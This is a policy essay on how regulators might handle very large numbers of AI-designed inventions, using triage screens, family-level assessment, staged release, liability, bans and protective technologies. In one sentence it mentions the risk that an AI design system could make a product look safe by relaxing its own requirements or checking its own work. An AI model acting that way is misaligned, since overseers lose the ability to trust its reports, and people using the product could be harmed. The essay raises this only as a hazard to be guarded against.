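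His main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose physics had turned out differently and anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade other physicists not to publish. Few would have listened unless he explained why, which would have spread the secret. Someone else would eventually have discovered it anyway.

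Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves away from its present condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, countries cannot reliably solve their common problems, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

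Suppose that one in every 1,000 inventions missed in the triage example is a black ball. With five misses a year, the chance of missing at least one black ball in a century is about 39 per cent. If AI multiplies the number of proposals by ten and the screen is no better, the chance reaches 39 per cent in ten years. The one-in-1,000 rate is hypothetical, and the true rate could be zero. But a screen that misses a fixed share of dangerous designs lets more of them through as their number rises. It would probably also be worse at catching black balls, because they are unlikely to resemble anything in its training data.

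Reviewers could sort inventions by whether the harm is reversible, as well as by how likely it is. If 1,000 of the 100,000 proposals involved organisms or other things that can spread on their own, specialists could examine all 1,000. That would be half as many reviews as the single screen's false alarms already cause.

Bostrom calls more caution and risk assessment "a weak and limited strategy", because an assessment lowers the risk only if someone acts on it. He considers two general remedies, much stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost any attempt at mass destruction. In one scenario, everyone wears a device that continuously sends video and sound to computers for analysis. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

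Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which are severe. A government with that system could crush any opposition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI may in any case let dictators rule without the human soldiers and officials who can now refuse to obey them. The system could prevent one kind of disaster but cause another, so there is good reason to try more limited proposals first.

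### Assessing whole families of inventions

Class-level assessment would save the most work. If 1,000 proposals fell into 50 classes, the former US Office of Technology Assessment could have published reports on all 50 in about 18 months. A reviewer would then only have to check that each new invention belonged to an assessed class and met the conditions for that class, such as a limit on the amount of a toxic metal.

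Members of the same family can differ in the property that causes harm. Methanol and ethanol are both simple alcohols, and their molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. People drink ethanol, but a small amount of methanol can blind them. AI could make such differences more common, because a system that searches for better performance may pick the member of a family that behaves least like the others.

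This objection is much weaker for social and economic effects. If cheap storage lets richer households leave the electricity grid, the effect hardly depends on which compound is in the battery. One good study of cheap storage could cover hundreds of compounds, while toxicologists would still have to examine compounds individually or in much narrower groups. Class-level assessment therefore suits expert offices and citizen panels, which already study whole fields, better than it suits safety regulators.

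### Limiting submissions

Computer scientists have already tried to ration reviews of AI-assisted work. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. For 2027 it limited each author to five papers and required authors to give their names and make their submissions public. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared that the 99-member programme committee would receive too many papers to discuss them meaningfully.

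STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, was expected to receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list has 1,665. The total doubled despite the limit, though it might have grown faster without one. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in the same year.

ICLR also set limits, but looser ones. No author could appear on more than 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded the year before. A stricter rule allowed each author only one paper none of whose authors was qualified to review for the conference. Such papers had made up about a fifth of submissions in 2026, and reviewers accepted them at about half the usual rate, but many were excellent. The organisers admit that the rule will hold back some good researchers and may tempt qualified reviewers to lend their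 names to papers they did not work on.

Companies could similarly get around a limit on inventions by filing through subsidiaries. A limit also takes no account of danger or value. Under a limit of five, a firm with six good medicines would have to hold one back, while another firm could submit five useless ones.

A conference can turn work away without deciding whether the public may use it, but a regulator can't, because a chemical that EPA refuses to review either stays off the market or goes on sale unexamined. STOC requires authors to post each paper publicly before the submission deadline, which for an algorithm already amounts to deployment. Its limit on submissions therefore saves reviewers' time without keeping any result out of circulation.

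### Making developers supply the proof and the money

Giving submitters more of the work can also save reviewers' time. Each STOC paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching 1,665 videos at 20 minutes each would take 555 hours, but since reviewers can skip them, most of the work falls on the authors.

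*Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for machines and devices that AI designs. They argue that the people responsible for a design must understand it well enough to judge its safety, and must also test it thoroughly. The AI system that produces a design should not be able to check its own work or change the requirements it has to meet, so that it cannot make a product look safe by relaxing a requirement.

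Requiring regulators to understand how a product works could exclude some useful ones. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials showed that it helps. Göpfert and colleagues want both explanation and testing, arguing that each makes up for errors in the other, but a regulator may sometimes have to accept very good tests without an explanation.

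Charging developers the full cost of each assessment could let review capacity grow with demand. Since 1992, Congress has let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. But toxicologists take time to train, and most university laboratories could not afford a $1 million fee that a large drug company could easily pay. Reviewers who depend on fees may also become reluctant to reject applications from the companies that pay them.

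Törnberg suggests that journals in which AI agents publish research ask for reviewing work instead of money. Whoever runs an agent would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions, and papers that are harder to check would require more credits. This would tie the supply of reviewing to the demand for it. Törnberg concedes that the system could encourage superficial reviews and collusion and keep newcomers out. The system would suit safety reviews poorly, because competitors would be judging one another's products.

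### Releasing inventions in stages

A regulator can let a few people use an invention, watch for harm, and then allow wider use. Göpfert and colleagues cite economic modelling that supports starting slowly, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's modelling does.

The number of users in each stage limits which harms it can detect. Suppose a battery injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one injury. A 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000 users, and someone still has to connect the injury to the battery. A stage must also last as long as the harm takes to appear, so a one-year trial provides very little evidence about cancer.

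Liability gives developers a reason to watch carefully for harm, since they pay for any they fail to prevent. It works best against companies with enough money to cover the damage. A firm with $10 million can lose no more than that, even if its product does $1 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would examine the product before covering it.

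AI may make it harder to decide who should pay. Göpfert and colleagues worry that responsibility will be spread across many people, and that companies will treat software errors as inevitable and blame the computer. A law could avoid much of this by making the company that sells the product liable, regardless of who or what designed it.

Staged release fails for anything that spreads by copying. A company that runs an algorithm on its own servers can admit users gradually, but once it publishes the code, it can no longer control who uses it. Liability fails for the largest disasters, since nobody could pay for the damage from a black ball and there might be no survivors to sue.

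### Developing protection first

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments can first support technologies that reduce the risks of others or replace them with something safer, and delay those that increase risk. The paper gives low-emission technologies as an example that governments already favour.

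The idea is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. Bostrom stated a version for catastrophic risks in 2002. He points out that order matters even if people will eventually invent everything. A vaccine, for example, is worth far more if it arrives before a new disease than after it.

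The proposal is especially useful when there are too many inventions to review, because some protections work even if no one has identified the dangerous invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stocks of protective equipment, and systems for detecting new pathogens. These would help against many diseases, including ones not identified by screening. AI systems could also search for protective inventions as readily as for any others, if asked.

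But governments must be able to tell which technologies are protective. In a later version of the proposal, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues accept that it requires both foresight and the power to change when technologies are developed, and they find that both are sometimes available. Collingridge would have doubted that the foresight is. Missile defence, which sounds purely protective, shows how hard it can be to tell. A country that could stop every enemy missile might feel free to strike first, and its rivals might attack before the defence was ready.

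Some dangers also lack an adequate defence. Bostrom notes that protection may remain much harder than destruction, in which case a head start on defence only delays the harm.

### Temporary bans

A ban can more directly give assessors time. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments worked well, but it was narrow and short, and the leading researchers knew one another.

Bostrom imagines a much harder case, a history in which nuclear bombs were easy to make. If the US government had tried to hide this by banning nuclear physics, it would have had to close university departments without explaining why. The dismissed physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Others would have leaked it, and scientists abroad would have discovered it for themselves. Bostrom concludes that stopping all research is unrealistic, but that giving up a few especially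 dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, can make sense.

A pause helps only if someone uses the time to assess the inventions. The old US office would have issued about 17 publications in six months, too few to make a difference to a backlog of thousands. But 19 months would be enough for one careful study of one dangerous family of inventions, as with the genome report. A short ban on a narrow class, with an end date and a study due by then, is therefore easier to defend than a general halt. The date needs to be firm because opponents of a technology have a reason to ask for more time.

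### The costs of caution

In the hypothetical triage example, the screen flags 21 harmless proposals for every dangerous one it catches. Some of the harmless ones might be valuable. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 200,000 people, and a year's extra review would find the fault nine times out of ten. Waiting would lose 10,000 lives and save 1,800 on average, so it would be better to release the drug and monitor it. If the fault could kill two million, waiting would save 18,000 lives on average and would be the better choice.

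Real regulators rarely know such numbers, and the two errors do not get equal attention. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, but nobody can identify the people who died because a good drug came a year late. Regulators therefore have more reason to fear approving too much than too little.

Rivalry between countries makes delay riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that authoritarian countries could grow faster if they are more willing to ignore environmental rules, and that AI-driven growth would turn a small lead into a decisive one. Caution in one country also does little good if others rush ahead with the same invention. Rivalry is therefore a serious objection to slow reviews of ordinary products, but a weaker one for black balls, since no government gains from an invention that would destroy its own country. Rivals could in principle agree to restrict black balls,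 though each would need a way to check that the others complied.

Every proposal also gives someone the power to reject inventions. Göpfert and colleagues are most concerned about the companies that supply the design systems. They argue that a monopoly over technological progress would be much more dangerous than a monopoly over one product, such as smartphones. A supplier that held many companies' unfinished designs would also attract hackers. So would a public body, because its list of flagged inventions would catalogue the world's most dangerous designs.

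Törnberg's safeguards for AI reviewers, written reasons for every decision and independent appeals, would also suit human reviewers. He warns that appeals can repeat the original bias unless the people who hear them are truly independent. Publishing the reasons is risky for the most dangerous designs, because fully explaining why a design is dangerous may teach people how to use it. A small group with security clearance could hear appeals about those designs in private, but outsiders would have to trust that the group was fair.

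### A possible combination

No single proposal covers every kind of invention, but several can be combined. The first checks could apply to the AI systems, which are far fewer than the inventions they design. Jimenez and colleagues recommend testing research systems for dangerous abilities before release and restricting what they can do in chemistry, biology and computer security. An AI system that can start physical experiments would need explicit permission, a record of its actions, and human approval at set points.

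Automated screens would then sort the designs. Any design that could spread by itself, or that others could use directly from a published description, would have to be checked before publication. The check on a new battery material could wait until a company wanted to manufacture it. Regulators would examine such products one at a time and release them in stages. Expert offices would study whole families of designs. Citizen panels, which could handle one or two families a year at the Danish pace, would take those that raised the sharpest disagreements about values.

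Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the designs that the screens passed. In the triage example, 97,907 proposals pass and five of them are dangerous. A sample of 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of including any of the five. If 500 dangerous designs had passed instead, the sample would probably include about five of them. Reviewers can therefore use sampling to discover that a screen is much worse than its makers believe, but not to confirm that no dangerous designs passed.

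This arrangement still depends on people submitting their designs. Someone who wants to do harm, or who runs an AI system privately and sees no reason to tell anyone, would avoid most of it. Only the protective technologies would still help.

### The law in December 2026

Parts of this system already exist in law, but the best-known rules apply to a type of product or to an AI system, regardless of whether a person or an AI proposed the design. EPA's chemical reviews, FDA's device rules and the DNA rules of November 2026 all apply to types of product.

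The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, mainly according to their uses and risks, and exempts those developed solely for scientific research. A medicine designed by AI needs approval in Europe because it is a medicine. None of these American and European rules requires an invention to be reviewed because an AI system proposed it. Some other country or American state may have a narrower law that does.

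In 2025 Göpfert and colleagues still described such measures as possibilities. They suggested requiring labels on AI-engineered products, or hidden marks in the design files. They also thought registering inventions might become more important for security as more people gain the ability to design harmful things.

A register would at least show how many AI-generated inventions there are, which nobody now knows. But AI authorship has serious weaknesses as a trigger for safety review. A compound is equally toxic whether a person or an AI thought of it. Once most engineers use AI for part of their work, a review rule based on AI authorship would cover either nearly everything or only what developers chose to admit. Patent applicants already have reason to play down the AI's part, and a rule that brought extra delay would give all other developers a reason to do so too.
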